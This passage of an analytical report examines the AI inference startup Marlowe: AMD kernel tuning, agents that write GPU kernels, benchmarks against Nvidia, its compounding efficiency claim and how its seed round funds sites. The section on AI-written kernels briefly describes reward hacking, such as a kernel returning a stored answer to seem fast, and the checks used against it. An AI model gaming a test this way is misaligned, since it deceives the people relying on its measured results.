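By late 2026 most popular open models can run on AMD's data-centre GPUs, since PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang all support ROCm. OpenAI and Microsoft plan to install Helios, which suggests that large buyers consider ROCm good enough for daily use. ROCm's weakness is uneven speed, since a common operation may run about as fast as the hardware allows while a less common one runs at a fraction of that.

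Hu and colleagues measured this unevenness in November 2025. The work came from the Stanford group of Chris Ré, who later helped start Marlowe, and four of its nine authors worked at AMD. On paper, AMD's MI355X is slightly faster than Nvidia's B200 at arithmetic in most number formats, and it has the same memory bandwidth and 288 gigabytes of memory compared with 180. But a handful of experts had written its fastest kernels in assembly, the chip's own low-level instructions, and they couldn't write them for every operation. For one attention operation used in training Llama models, AMD's kernel library reached 30% of the best speed available and PyTorch reached 24%.

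HipKittens is a set of building blocks for writing AMD kernels in C++. The programmer works with tiles, small rectangular pieces of a matrix, and uses simple commands to load, multiply and store them. The software arranges each tile in memory so that the chip can read it quickly. The Stanford group had already built a similar system, ThunderKittens, for Nvidia GPUs. Its commands carried over well to AMD, but the methods used to carry them out needed rethinking.

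The main change was in how the chip overlaps fetching data with arithmetic. Fast kernels on Nvidia GPUs often divide their threads into producers, which fetch data, and consumers, which calculate. An AMD GPU gives every thread a fixed share of its registers, the fastest memory on the chip, so producers hold registers that the consumers could have used. The consumers must then work on smaller tiles and fetch data more often. In one large matrix multiplication, this design reached at most 1,278 trillion operations per second. When two groups of threads took turns fetching and calculating instead, the kernel reached 1,610 trillion. Nvidia's CUTLASS library reached 1,570 trillion on an Nvidia GPU.

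AMD's hardware can feed matrix instructions from either half of its registers, but the company's compiler allowed only one half, so programs wasted time copying numbers between the two. HipKittens lets programmers bypass the compiler and assign the registers themselves. The table shows the effect on an attention kernel, in trillions of operations per second.

| Version of the kernel | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
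|---|---|---|
| HipKittens, compiler assigns registers | 855 | 909 |
| HipKittens, programmer assigns registers | 1,024 | 1,091 |
| AMD's hand-written assembly | 1,018 | 1,169 |

The researchers also had to work around the chip's structure. An MI355X has eight smaller processors, each with its own cache, and another cache that all eight share. When the kernel handed out work in row order, the processors found data in their own caches only 36% of the time. Raising that to 79% without regard to the shared cache reduced overall bandwidth. HipKittens used an order that took both caches into account, and the kernel ran 19% faster than it did with row order. AMD hadn't documented the order in which threads read data for some memory instructions, so the researchers wrote a program to work it out.

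The finished kernels ran about as fast as AMD's assembly code on the most common operations. On some less common ones, they were 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as any alternative. One of these was attention with a head size of 64 (each key and value is a list of 64 numbers), which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses.

Marlowe can't expect gains that large across a whole site. Some of the biggest gaps were in the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights during training and plays no part in inference. A faster kernel also speeds up only its own share of the work. If attention takes 15% of a decode step, doubling its speed makes the whole step about 8% faster. The tests used the MI325X and MI355X, so engineers will have to test the MI455X in Helios separately.

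A new GPU, even one from Nvidia, can run below its potential for a long time. Hu and colleagues note that two years passed between the release of Nvidia's H100 and the first open-source attention kernels to reach peak performance on it. Helios will probably still have unused speed when Marlowe installs it in 2027, so Marlowe's engineers would have room to speed it up. Ré's involvement may help them do that sooner. But the group released HipKittens publicly, so other operators of AMD GPUs can use it too.

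### Kernels written by AI

Kernel writing suits AI systems because a computer can check most of the result. An AI agent can write a kernel, compare its output with a trusted version, time it and try again, with no person involved until the end. In November 2025, Hu and colleagues saw early promise in AI-written kernels but warned that models struggled to use new hardware features. They also warned of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a test without doing the intended task. For example, a kernel might seem very fast because it returns a stored answer from an earlier run.

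AI models have become much better at programming since then, and by July 2026 a San Francisco startup called Infinity was selling this kind of work. Its agent, Ignition, writes the kernels, compilers, debuggers and measuring tools that a new chip needs. Human engineers decide which tools it builds. According to The Next Web, Infinity reported that Ignition raised one model's output from about 1,400 to more than 20,000 tokens per second in a day.

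The fourteenfold increase depends heavily on the starting point. SiliconANGLE's *Infinity raises $15M to run AI inference on any chipset* (2026) describes a one-day test in which Ignition produced 34% more tokens than vLLM with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one Nvidia H100. The two articles are probably about the same test, though neither confirms it. If they are, vLLM was producing about 15,000 tokens per second:

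20,000 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 14,900.

Infinity's first version would then have been about a tenth as fast as vLLM, which is free, and most of the speedup would have been catching up to vLLM. A 34% gain over vLLM in one day is still a strong result, because many skilled people have tuned vLLM for the H100.

The figure is also the total output of a large batch. An H100 can read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights about 200 times a second, so producing 20,000 tokens per second would normally take at least 100 simultaneous requests. A programmer waiting for a single answer might see a smaller gain, or none. The test involved no porting, because the chip was Nvidia's.

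Infinity's work with the chipmaker d-Matrix is closer to what Marlowe needs. Within 10 hours, Ignition had matrix multiplication running at up to 92% of the theoretical peak of d-Matrix's Corsair accelerator, by spreading the work over all 32 of the chip's computing units. Matrix multiplication is the easiest operation to run near peak speed, however. Within 10 days, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 were running entirely on the chip, though neither article gives the speed of the complete models. Ten days is still fast for getting three models to run on an unfamiliar chip, and some of the processors at Microsoft failed at this step.

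An AI system writing code for a new chip has few examples to work from, because programmers have published far more CUDA code than code for Corsair or Etched's chip. Infinity deals with this partly by building decompilers, which turn a chip's existing programs back into readable code that the agent can study and change. SiliconANGLE reports that Ignition also keeps a record of what worked and what failed, so it doesn't have to solve the same problem twice. Infinity guards against faulty kernels by checking results bit for bit and looking for programs that overwrite memory they shouldn't.

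Etched seems to be automating the same work for its own chip. It has advertised for people to build "RL environments for recursive kernel generation". RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score. Here the model would presumably write kernels for Etched's hardware and be scored on their correctness and speed.

### Whether the work stays scarce

AI-written kernels help Marlowe most at the start. A company with 30 employees could hardly support two unrelated kinds of accelerator by hand while new models keep arriving. With AI agents doing most of the coding, a few specialists could direct and check the work. The plan assumes that Marlowe can make its chosen hardware work well, which is more plausible now than it would have been in 2025.

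The same tools shorten any lead Marlowe gains. Suppose an important new model appears every 90 days, and Marlowe has it running well on Etched's racks immediately. If a rival needs 60 days to do the same, Marlowe has an advantage two-thirds of the time, but if the rival needs 10 days, that falls to one-ninth.

Infinity's fee gives a rough idea of what tuning alone may be worth. It is generally about 20% of what a customer saves on additional computing. If a customer with $10 million of accelerators gets 34% more output from them, it avoids buying about $3.4 million of new ones, pays Infinity roughly $680,000 and keeps the other $2.7 million. To keep most of the gain for itself, a cloud company would need to offer more than faster kernels.

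Practical experience with the machines is harder to copy. Few companies have an Etched rack to test on, and Marlowe expects to run one of the first large sites. Its engineers would learn which parts fail, how the chips behave after months of heavy use, and what a coding company's requests look like at the busiest hour. An AI agent with no access to the racks can't learn these things, and reliability tests take weeks even when the agent can write a kernel in an hour. But Etched will learn much of this too, because its engineers will help fix the faults, and it can pass the fixes on to other buyers.

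## The claim of two to three times more output per watt and per dollar

Marlowe estimates that gains of 10% to 20% in each layer of its data centres would compound into two to three times as many tokens per watt and per dollar as "conventional GPU clouds" produce, in Peddie's wording. Accounts differ on the baseline. Globes gives it as "the infrastructure currently in use", which covers far more than GPU clouds, and Stanciuc mentions an advantage in "performance and cost" without saying over whom.

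If the gains multiply, improving n layers by a fraction g each raises output to (1 + g)ⁿ times its old level.

| Layers improved | 10% each | 15% each | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.75 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 2.49 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 2.66 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 3.06 | 4.30 |
| 12 | 3.14 | 5.35 | 8.92 |

Doubling output takes eight layers at 10% or four at 20%. Tripling it takes twelve layers at 10% or seven at 20%.

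Nexithon Technologies lists four layers: chips, networking, power management and software. Peddie lists five areas: processor selection, model optimisation, networking, power management and request routing. With five areas, Marlowe would need an average gain of about 15% per area to double its output and 25% to triple it. With four layers, it would need 19% and 32%. Marlowe's own percentages are therefore too low to produce a threefold advantage on either list, though it may divide its data centres into more layers than the press accounts mention.

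One layer could also contribute far more than 20%. Chip E in the study by Wang and colleagues decoded 2.1 times as fast as an H100 server, and a gain of that size would leave little for the other layers to contribute. But the advantage would then come mostly from a better chip, which a rival could also buy.

### When the gains multiply

Two gains multiply when neither affects the other. If a site draws 1.3 watts for every watt that reaches its racks, and better cooling cuts this to 1.1, the racks can use 18% more power from the same grid connection. If faster kernels also produce 20% more tokens per watt at the rack, the site produces 1.18 × 1.2 = 1.42 times as many tokens.

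Gains within a single decode step usually combine less well, because each one speeds up only its own share of the time. Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds, with 50 for reading memory, 20 for arithmetic, 20 for exchanges between chips and 10 for scheduling. If engineers make each part 20% faster, the step takes 83.3 milliseconds and output rises by 20%, not the 107% that multiplying the four gains would give.

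Two layers can also remove the same waste. In the original step, a faster network might cut the exchanges from 20 milliseconds to 5, which would raise output by 18%. Software might instead let the chips read memory during the exchanges, which would hide all 20 milliseconds and raise output by 25%. Compounding the two gains gives 47%, but an operator that did both would get only 25%, because the software had already hidden the delay that the network shortened.

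A change at one layer can sometimes make a change at another more effective. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over dozens of chips can be useless on a slow network and very effective on a fast one, so combining it with a faster network may achieve more than the separate gains suggest. This is a good reason to design hardware and software together, as Marlowe proposes, but Nvidia and AMD also do this when they design complete racks.

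Some layers have little room for improvement. Nvidia states a power usage effectiveness of 1.1 for its Vera Rubin systems, meaning that the whole building draws 1.1 watts for each watt the computers use. Even perfect cooling would add only 10% to that building's output. Request routing will also add little at Marlowe's first site, which will use only Etched hardware. Routing can still send each request to the rack that holds its cache, but the operator of an Nvidia cluster can do that too.

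### Independent measurements of AMD and Nvidia

The most relevant public test is InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, a benchmark that the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a version that replays the work of coding agents, with contexts of up to a million tokens. More than 95% of the text is already in the KV cache. SemiAnalysis checks accuracy at every measured point and mostly uses the standard software that customers run.

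The table compares the cost per million tokens on Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X, the generation before Helios, for this kind of work. Both chips run GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, using 8-bit numbers. The figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison* as of early September.

| Speed for each user | Nvidia B200 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| 98 tokens per second | $0.056 | $0.057 |
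| 151 tokens per second | $0.073 | $0.085 |
| 203 tokens per second | $0.110 | $0.099 |

The costs are low partly because they cover every token in a request, including the many the chip can read from its cache. Neither GPU is ahead by more than about 16%, so switching from one to the other gives at best about as much gain as one of Marlowe's layers.

Software can make a much larger difference. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that with the open-source engine SGLang, Nvidia hardware was up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's on GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second per user. A companion article with the same title found that AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range when it ran AMD's own engine, ATOM. This is strong evidence for Marlowe's view that poor software can make a good chip perform badly. But AMD wrote the better software, and Marlowe's competitors can use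 it too.

Rankings also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* records one reversal between the MI355X and the B200 on 21 August. AMD still trailed when the machines served many users, despite its larger memory, because its kernels for that arrangement needed more work. For GLM 5.3 at 145 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis also lists the MI355X at 10,725 tokens per second per chip, more than twice the 4,916 used for the table's middle row. A change of software or number format could explain the difference. A benchmark figure is therefore little help in checking Marlowe's claim without its date and settings.

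Nvidia has a much larger lead in some tests with fixed prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. In late August, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* put the GB300's cost at $0.006 to $0.016 per million tokens, against $0.049 to $0.124 for the MI355X. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* shows Nvidia's GB200 ahead by a factor of seven to twelve. However, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* shows that the MI355X was cheaper on the Kimi K2 models at the highest of three speeds, at $0.258 against the GB200's $0.334.

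Much of Nvidia's lead probably comes from connecting more GPUs together. The GB200 and GB300 closely connect 72 GPUs in one rack, which suits mixture-of-experts models, while the MI355X usually comes in servers of eight. Helios also connects 72 GPUs, so it could close much of the gap. SemiAnalysis also warns that, for systems with separate prefill and decode pools, it may base the cost on only one pool's chips, which would make those systems look cheaper than they are.

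MLPerf Inference, run by the industry group MLCommons, is the other main public benchmark. Chipmakers enter their own results under common rules. In the September round, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs had the highest output on DeepSeek-R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). But it had 78% more GPUs than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 entries, which used 288. The GB300 led on gpt-oss-120b, and AMD beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B. These results don't show a general advantage for AMD that Marlowe could build on.

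### Results for Etched and Helios

There appears to be no independent benchmark of either machine Marlowe plans to use. Etched demonstrated its hardware privately to the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy, Noam Brown and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Forkast, but none appears to have published measurements. In August Etched claimed "best in class throughput and latency", according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*, but gave no figures that a buyer could compare with Nvidia's.

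Quilici and colleagues expected to add Helios to InferenceX by the end of 2026, but no result had appeared by early December. According to Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, AMD itself reported that the MI455X, the GPU in Helios, reached 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Rubin. AMD used MLPerf's offline setting, which puts no limit on how long each answer takes. That setting suits overnight work, but it doesn't show how well the GPU would serve a programmer waiting for an answer.

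### Tokens per watt and tokens per dollar

Marlowe projects the same two- to threefold gain in output per watt and per dollar, but the two measures often diverge. The next table compares the GB300 with the MI355X on GLM 5.3 in the agent test, using SemiAnalysis figures from early September. Each row requires a faster response for each user than the row above.

| Required speed | Cost per million tokens, GB300 | Cost per million tokens, MI355X | Tokens per second per megawatt, GB300 | Tokens per second per megawatt, MI355X |
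|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.037 | $0.043 | 8.1 million | 4.6 million |
| Middle | $0.067 | $0.073 | 4.5 million | 2.7 million |
| Highest | $0.115 | $0.096 | 2.6 million | 2.1 million |

At the highest speed, AMD's MI355X produces more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 but fewer per watt. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large cloud company pays $2.31 an hour to own and run a GB300 and $1.50 for an MI355X. These costs and the table imply that SemiAnalysis allots about 2.1 kilowatts to each GPU. The GB300 produces about 27% more tokens from that power, but it costs 54% more per hour.

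The comparison also depends on which Nvidia machine is used. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, AMD's MI355X produced 14% fewer tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's B300 at the lowest speed and 44% fewer at the highest. But AMD's deficit against the GB300 shrank as the required speed rose.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an accelerator. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1 kilowatts cost 17 cents an hour, about 11% of the MI355X's hourly cost of $1.50. If Marlowe cut power use by a sixth without changing the output, it would get 20% more tokens per watt but save only about 2% of the cost. It could gain more by using the spare power to run additional racks, which would spread the cost of the building over more chips. Even so, most of a two- to threefold gain per dollar would have to come from producing more tokens with each chip or paying less for each one.

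"Per dollar" can refer to the price of renting a machine or the cost of owning it. *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), by the technology research firm Signal65, used average rents of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. It found that the MI355X had 0.86 times the B200's output on Kimi-K2.6 but produced 1.42 times as many tokens per dollar. On gpt-oss-120b, the MI355X's tokens per dollar reached 2.15 times the B200's, which is within Marlowe's projected range.

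Those averages come from different groups of clouds. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) includes TensorWave, the AMD-only cloud that hosted the AMD tests, and RunPod, for which it lists only a B200 price. Vultr rents both, at $2.59 and $3.50. At Vultr's prices AMD's advantage on Kimi-K2.6 falls from 1.42 to

0.86 × 3.50 ÷ 2.59 = 1.16.

With SemiAnalysis's ownership costs of $1.50 and $1.73, the advantage disappears, but on gpt-oss-120b it falls from 2.15 to 1.50. Marlowe intends to own its accelerators, so these costs are a better guide than rents, although a startup will probably pay more per chip than the very large buyer SemiAnalysis assumes. Marlowe's customers could also get much of the saving from another cloud, because AMD chips are cheap to rent.

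### Which GPU cloud Marlowe would beat

An average GPU cloud is fairly easy to beat because some of its machines are idle or badly set up. Suppose a cloud keeps its GPUs busy 40% of the time and Marlowe keeps identical ones busy 80% of the time. Marlowe would get about twice as many tokens per dollar, since an idle GPU costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. If an idle GPU draws 30% of its full power, Marlowe's tokens per watt would rise by only 35%. A steady contract with one large coding company could produce such a gain without any unusual chips.

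A cloud with old GPUs is also a weak baseline. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, did badly on the new Kimi K3 model partly because nobody had written the special kernels it needed. Marlowe could report a large advantage over such a cloud that came as much from the cloud's neglected software as from Marlowe's own engineering.

A well-tuned Nvidia cluster is much harder to beat. One important technique is multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which extra parts of the main model guess several tokens ahead, so no separate draft model is needed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reported in February that the technique cut the GB300's cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens per second per user. The drop is probably so large because a GB300 without the technique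 can reach that speed only with very few users at once. At that particular speed, any cloud that turned it on would gain far more than Marlowe projects from all its layers.

Nvidia and AMD disagree about whether such a technique belongs in a comparison. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* objected that an Nvidia benchmark used 4-bit numbers and guessed three tokens ahead, while AMD's default was to guess one. AMD's "equal footing" comparison used 8-bit numbers and turned the guessing off, which made the MI355X cheaper than the GB300 when each user received at least 60 tokens per second. But a real operator would leave a useful feature on, so a comparison meant to help buyers should let each side use its best settings, provided the answers stay equally good.

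Marlowe would also have to keep up with improvements to this baseline. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Nvidia's software raised its MLPerf results by as much as 1.6 times since the previous round, a larger gain than four layers improved by 10% each would give. Quilici and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis's agent test has led developers to submit more than 70 improvements to public inference software. Some will help Marlowe's AMD site, but those written for Nvidia's GPUs will raise the output of the clouds Marlowe wants to beat.

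Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, appeared in MLPerf for the first time in September, as Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, noted. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a 72-GPU system was 95% faster than the GB300. This is a large improvement but well short of the tenfold gain per megawatt, at most, that NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims for the platform. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's ownership cost at $3.61 an hour, 56% more than the GB300's. If the 95% applies to each GPU, Rubin produces about 25% more tokens per dollar:

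1.95 ÷ 1.56 = 1.25.

An operator with 2.5 times the GB300's output per dollar would then have only twice Rubin's.

AMD claims that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than competing racks. If that held for Marlowe's work, the other four areas on Peddie's list would have to contribute about 11% each to double Rubin's output per dollar, or 23% each to triple it. An Nvidia cloud can also tune its models, network, power and routing, which makes even the 11% gains look hard to achieve. Marlowe could plausibly double the output of an ordinary GPU cloud. To double that of a well-run Vera Rubin site, it would need chips far better than Nvidia's for the work in question, and there is no public evidence yet that Etched or AMD has them.

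### How to test the claim fairly

Peddie (2026), in *AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons*, advises buyers to ask for energy use, supplier quotations and measured performance on their own work. For Marlowe, a useful test would take a few weeks of requests from its coding customer and replay them, with the same timing and caches, on Marlowe's site and on two Nvidia systems: an ordinary rented cluster and a well-tuned Vera Rubin rack. Engineers on each side would have the same time to prepare.

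All three systems would run the same model. They could use different number formats, but only if the model solved as many coding tasks on each system. Without that check, an operator could raise its tokens per watt by using a lower-precision format that made the answers slightly worse.

The response limits should cover both the wait for the first token and the speed of the rest. SemiAnalysis warns that a single combined score can hide a poor result on one of them. A reasonable rule might require 95% of answers to start within two seconds and then arrive at 100 tokens per second or faster. Tokens from answers that missed the limits wouldn't count, so a site that generated 100 million tokens a second but delivered 15% of them too late would score 85 million.

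The testers should measure power at the building's meter so that the total includes cooling, ordinary processors, network switches and idle racks. InferenceX uses provisioned power, the amount an operator has to reserve for each chip. On that basis, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found Nvidia well ahead on energy per token in February. A full comparison would give both figures, because provisioned power determines how many racks a grid connection can support and metered power determines the electricity bill.

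The cost should include every chip in the prefill and decode pools, along with the network, building, electricity, repairs, borrowing and the engineers who adapt the software. Staff costs are especially important because Marlowe proposes to replace Nvidia's finished software with its own work. If a supplier seeking publicity sells Marlowe a first batch of chips at an unusually low price, the calculation should use the price Marlowe would pay for the next batch.

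Marlowe could test the compounding claim separately by switching on its improvements one at a time and then all together. If faster networking and better routing each added 15% alone and 32% together, the gains would have multiplied. If they added 18% together, they would have removed mostly the same waste. The coding company could run a simpler test without Marlowe's help by sending matched samples of its work to Marlowe and to its existing provider, then comparing the bills, delays and number of tasks completed.

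## What $277 million pays for

Marlowe has to pay for racks, networking and a hall with power before it can show that its projected advantage is real. Its seed round is very large for a company founded in May, but it wouldn't cover even one site of the smallest planned size. Lenders, landlords or customers will have to cover most of the cost.

### What the valuation implies

Investors can quote a startup's valuation before the new money arrives (pre-money) or after it (post-money). If Marlowe's $1.15 billion is post-money, $277 million bought 24% of the company:

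277 ÷ 1,150 = 0.241.

If the valuation is pre-money, the company was worth $1,427 million after the investment, and the investors got 19%. Marlowe hasn't said whether it is pre-money or post-money. Houlihan Lokey (2023), an investment bank, describes the headline valuations in press releases as typically post-money, so the investors probably got 24%.

The earlier round led by Eclipse makes that guess less certain, because the $277 million probably bought shares at two different prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Eclipse's group put in $40 million for 25% of Marlowe, at a post-money valuation of $160 million. Accel's group then put in the other $237 million for 21%, at a valuation of $1.15 billion. The new shares would dilute the first group's stake to about 20%, and the two groups together would own about 40% of the company.

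The headline valuation also treats every share as worth as much as the newest ones. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If Marlowe's investors have that right and the company sells for $300 million, they could take $277 million, leaving $23 million for everyone else. Marlowe hasn't published the round's terms.

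Selling more shares would be an expensive way to build data centres. The 50-megawatt AMD site in the earlier estimate would hold 250 Helios racks, which would cost about $1.3 billion at the price of $5 million to $5.5 million each that Mujtaba reported. To raise that from shareholders at today's valuation, Marlowe would have to give up more than half of the company:

1.3 ÷ (1.15 + 1.3) = 0.53.

### Very large seed rounds

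Several AI startups have raised larger seed rounds than Marlowe. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. GeekWire reports a $1.1 billion seed round for Ineffable Intelligence, the startup of David Silver, who created the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

Two smaller companies are closer to Marlowe's business. Unconventional AI, which is designing computers that use far less energy, raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*. Inferact, founded by the creators of the inference program vLLM, raised $150 million at an $800 million valuation in January 2026, according to Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised it. If all the valuations are post-money, investors got 11% of Unconventional AI,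 19% of Inferact and 24% of Marlowe. Marlowe may have had to sell a larger share because it will spend much of the money on equipment that a rival could also buy.

A seed round used to pay for a few people to find out whether a product worked and whether anyone wanted it. The label is now a poor guide to a company's size or progress. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Gimlet Labs, which already had yearly revenue of at least $10 million, raised $80 million in March in what it called a Series A, the round that normally follows the seed. Marlowe raised more than three times as much in its seed round, when it had no site open.

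Unconventional AI's $475 million pays for prototypes over several years. Its founder, Naveen Rao, called it the first phase of a plan that could reach $1 billion, and UrbanGeekz (2025) reported that the rest would come in instalments. Marlowe also plans to raise money in stages, but it will need more for every site it adds, even if the technology works perfectly. A software company like Inferact can take on many new customers without buying a rack for each one.

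If the company fails, investors can sell its equipment, unless a lender has first claim on the racks. *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* warns that seed rounds resembling growth financings concentrate risk in fewer companies and make the next round harder to raise. Marlowe will probably face that problem early, since its next investors will want to see a working site and perhaps a valuation above $1.15 billion.

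### How many megawatts the money would buy

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. The estimate appears in *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information. It covers a complete site, presumably with Nvidia's hardware.

The price of Helios allows a rough estimate of what AMD's hardware would cost. If each rack draws 200 kilowatts, as in the earlier example, a megawatt supports five racks, which cost $25 million to $27.5 million in total. A building with its power and cooling equipment might add an assumed $12 million per megawatt. The racks and building together would cost between $37 million and $39.5 million, before the network between racks, spare parts and installation.

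The table shows how far $277 million would go if Marlowe spent all of it on one site and nothing on salaries.

| How Marlowe pays | Its own money per megawatt | Capacity for $277 million |
|---|---|---|
| Buys everything, at Huang's upper estimate | $50 million | 5.5 megawatts |
| Buys the building and Helios racks | $37–39.5 million | 7–7.5 megawatts |
| Leases the building and buys the racks | $25–27.5 million | 10–11 megawatts |
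| Leases the building and borrows 80% of the racks' price | $5–5.5 million | 50–55 megawatts |

Only the last arrangement reaches the "tens of megawatts" that Marlowe plans for each site. Even that calculation leaves out rent, electricity and interest, which Marlowe would have to pay from the first month, whether or not the customer had started paying. The result also depends on how much power the racks draw. If each drew 250 kilowatts, a megawatt would supply only four racks, which would cost $20 million to $22 million.

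Etched hasn't published a price for its rack, so the cost of the December site is harder to estimate. A supplier that needs a large public installation might accept a low price or late payment. But if the racks cost as much per megawatt as Helios, 20 megawatts of them would come to at least $500 million, almost twice the seed round.

Nexithon Technologies describes the round's modest size as deliberate restraint, while Faisal expects Marlowe to need far more capital. Both can be right, but the money Marlowe has raised won't cover its two announced sites unless others pay for most of the equipment.

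### Owning or leasing

No published account specifies whether Marlowe will own or lease its buildings. Peddie lists data centre infrastructure among the planned purchases, but a tenant may also have to pay for such infrastructure, including liquid-cooling pipes and heavier power connections, to fit new racks into an existing hall.

Leasing saves cash at the start but creates a long commitment. At a hypothetical rent of $150 a month per kilowatt, a 20-megawatt hall would cost $36 million a year. If the lease ran for ten years and the customer's contract for three, Marlowe would owe another $252 million in rent after the contract ended.

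Marlowe could also lease the accelerators. A leasing company would buy the racks and charge a monthly fee, and it would ask much the same questions as a lender. Alternatively, a customer could own the racks and pay Marlowe to install and run them. Marlowe would then need much less capital, but it would give up most of the profit from using the racks better. InternetUA mentions help with customers' financing, which could cover either arrangement or an ordinary loan.

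### The rise in construction costs

Marlowe says that building a data centre costs 40% more than in 2020, an average rise of just under 6% a year. The figure is plausible, but the reports on the funding repeat it without naming the data behind it.

*AI Inference Systems Startup Marlowe Raises $277M* (Blake, 2026) puts the median cost per square foot at about $570, up from $415 in 2025, which is a 37% increase in roughly a year. If Marlowe's 40% measured the same thing, costs would have risen only about 2% between 2020 and 2025, a period of high inflation. Either the two figures cover different kinds of building or different costs, or one of them is wrong. Blake credits the prices only to "available industry data", so they can't be used to correct Marlowe's figure.

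Cost per square foot is also a poor guide to cost per megawatt, because a hall full of 200-kilowatt racks needs much less floor space per megawatt than an older hall, but more elaborate cooling.

The 40% rise in building costs since 2020 has a fairly small effect on Marlowe's budget. If a building costs $12 million per megawatt now, it would have cost about $8.6 million in 2020. The $3.4 million difference is about 9% of the estimated cost per megawatt of a site with Helios racks. A shortage of finished buildings with power may matter more, because their owners can charge tenants like Marlowe higher prices. Blake writes that about half of the US data centre projects due for completion in 2026 have been delayed or cancelled, mainly because of power.

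### How a loan for one site works

The founders haven't published details of how they will finance each site, but companies usually finance this kind of asset in the following way.

A customer first signs a contract for a fixed amount of computing over several years. The safest kind for a lender is take-or-pay, which requires the customer to pay whether or not it uses the machines. The operator then sets up a separate company to hold the contract and the racks. A lender advances most of the racks' purchase price, with the racks and the contract as security, and the operator pays the rest. Once the site opens, the customer's payments cover electricity, rent and staff, then interest and repayment of the loan, and the operator keeps anything left over. If the site fails, the lender can take the racks and the contract but usually has no claim on the operator's other sites, unless the operator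 has guaranteed the debt.

Suppose Marlowe buys 100 Helios racks for $500 million, enough for 20 megawatts. It borrows 80% of the price at 10% interest and repays the loan in four equal yearly payments of $126 million. The customer pays $200 million a year, and running the site costs $50 million. Apart from the rack price, these numbers are invented. Marlowe would have $24 million a year left:

200 − 50 − 126 = 24.

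The customer's $200 million works out to about $3.17 per GPU-hour if all 7,200 GPUs run all year. If the customer paid per token and the racks produced 15% fewer tokens than planned, income would fall to $170 million, leaving Marlowe $6 million short of the yearly payment. With a fixed rent, Marlowe could still make the payment. A lender would therefore care at least as much about whether Marlowe's contracts charge a fixed rent or per token as about its projected tokens per watt.

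Marlowe would own the racks debt-free after the fourth year. Most of its profit would then depend on how much the racks could still earn, so their useful life matters as much to Marlowe as to the lender.

### The customer's credit

A lender would look first at the customer, whose payments repay the loan. The Information's article quotes Nick Robbins, a vice president of the cloud company CoreWeave, as saying that capital markets will always finance construction for "investment-grade customer contracts", meaning contracts with customers that a rating agency considers unlikely to default. CoreWeave is one of the largest borrowers in the business, so Robbins has an interest in making such loans sound routine, but a lender still has good reason to prefer a customer like Microsoft to a startup.

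Marlowe's coding customer could have no credit rating even if it is growing very quickly, and its income may depend on further investment. A lender might then ask for a shorter loan, a deposit from the customer, or more money from Marlowe.

Another company can also lend its credit to the project. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of Nebius, another cloud company, told the same panel that Meta had agreed to buy any capacity covered by their deal that Nebius couldn't sell to others. Lenders could then rely on Meta to pay if Nebius failed to find other customers. Marlowe hasn't announced anything similar.

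A chipmaker could provide the same kind of support by promising to repay a loan or rent the machines if the customer left. AMD would have a reason to do this for Marlowe, since the loan would buy AMD's racks. A lender would value the promise because AMD has large sales of other products.

A guarantee from Etched would be worth less. If Etched's first racks performed badly, the coding company might leave, the racks would lose their resale value, and Etched would be short of new orders. The lender would then be calling on the guarantee when Etched was least able to pay.

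### How long the chips last

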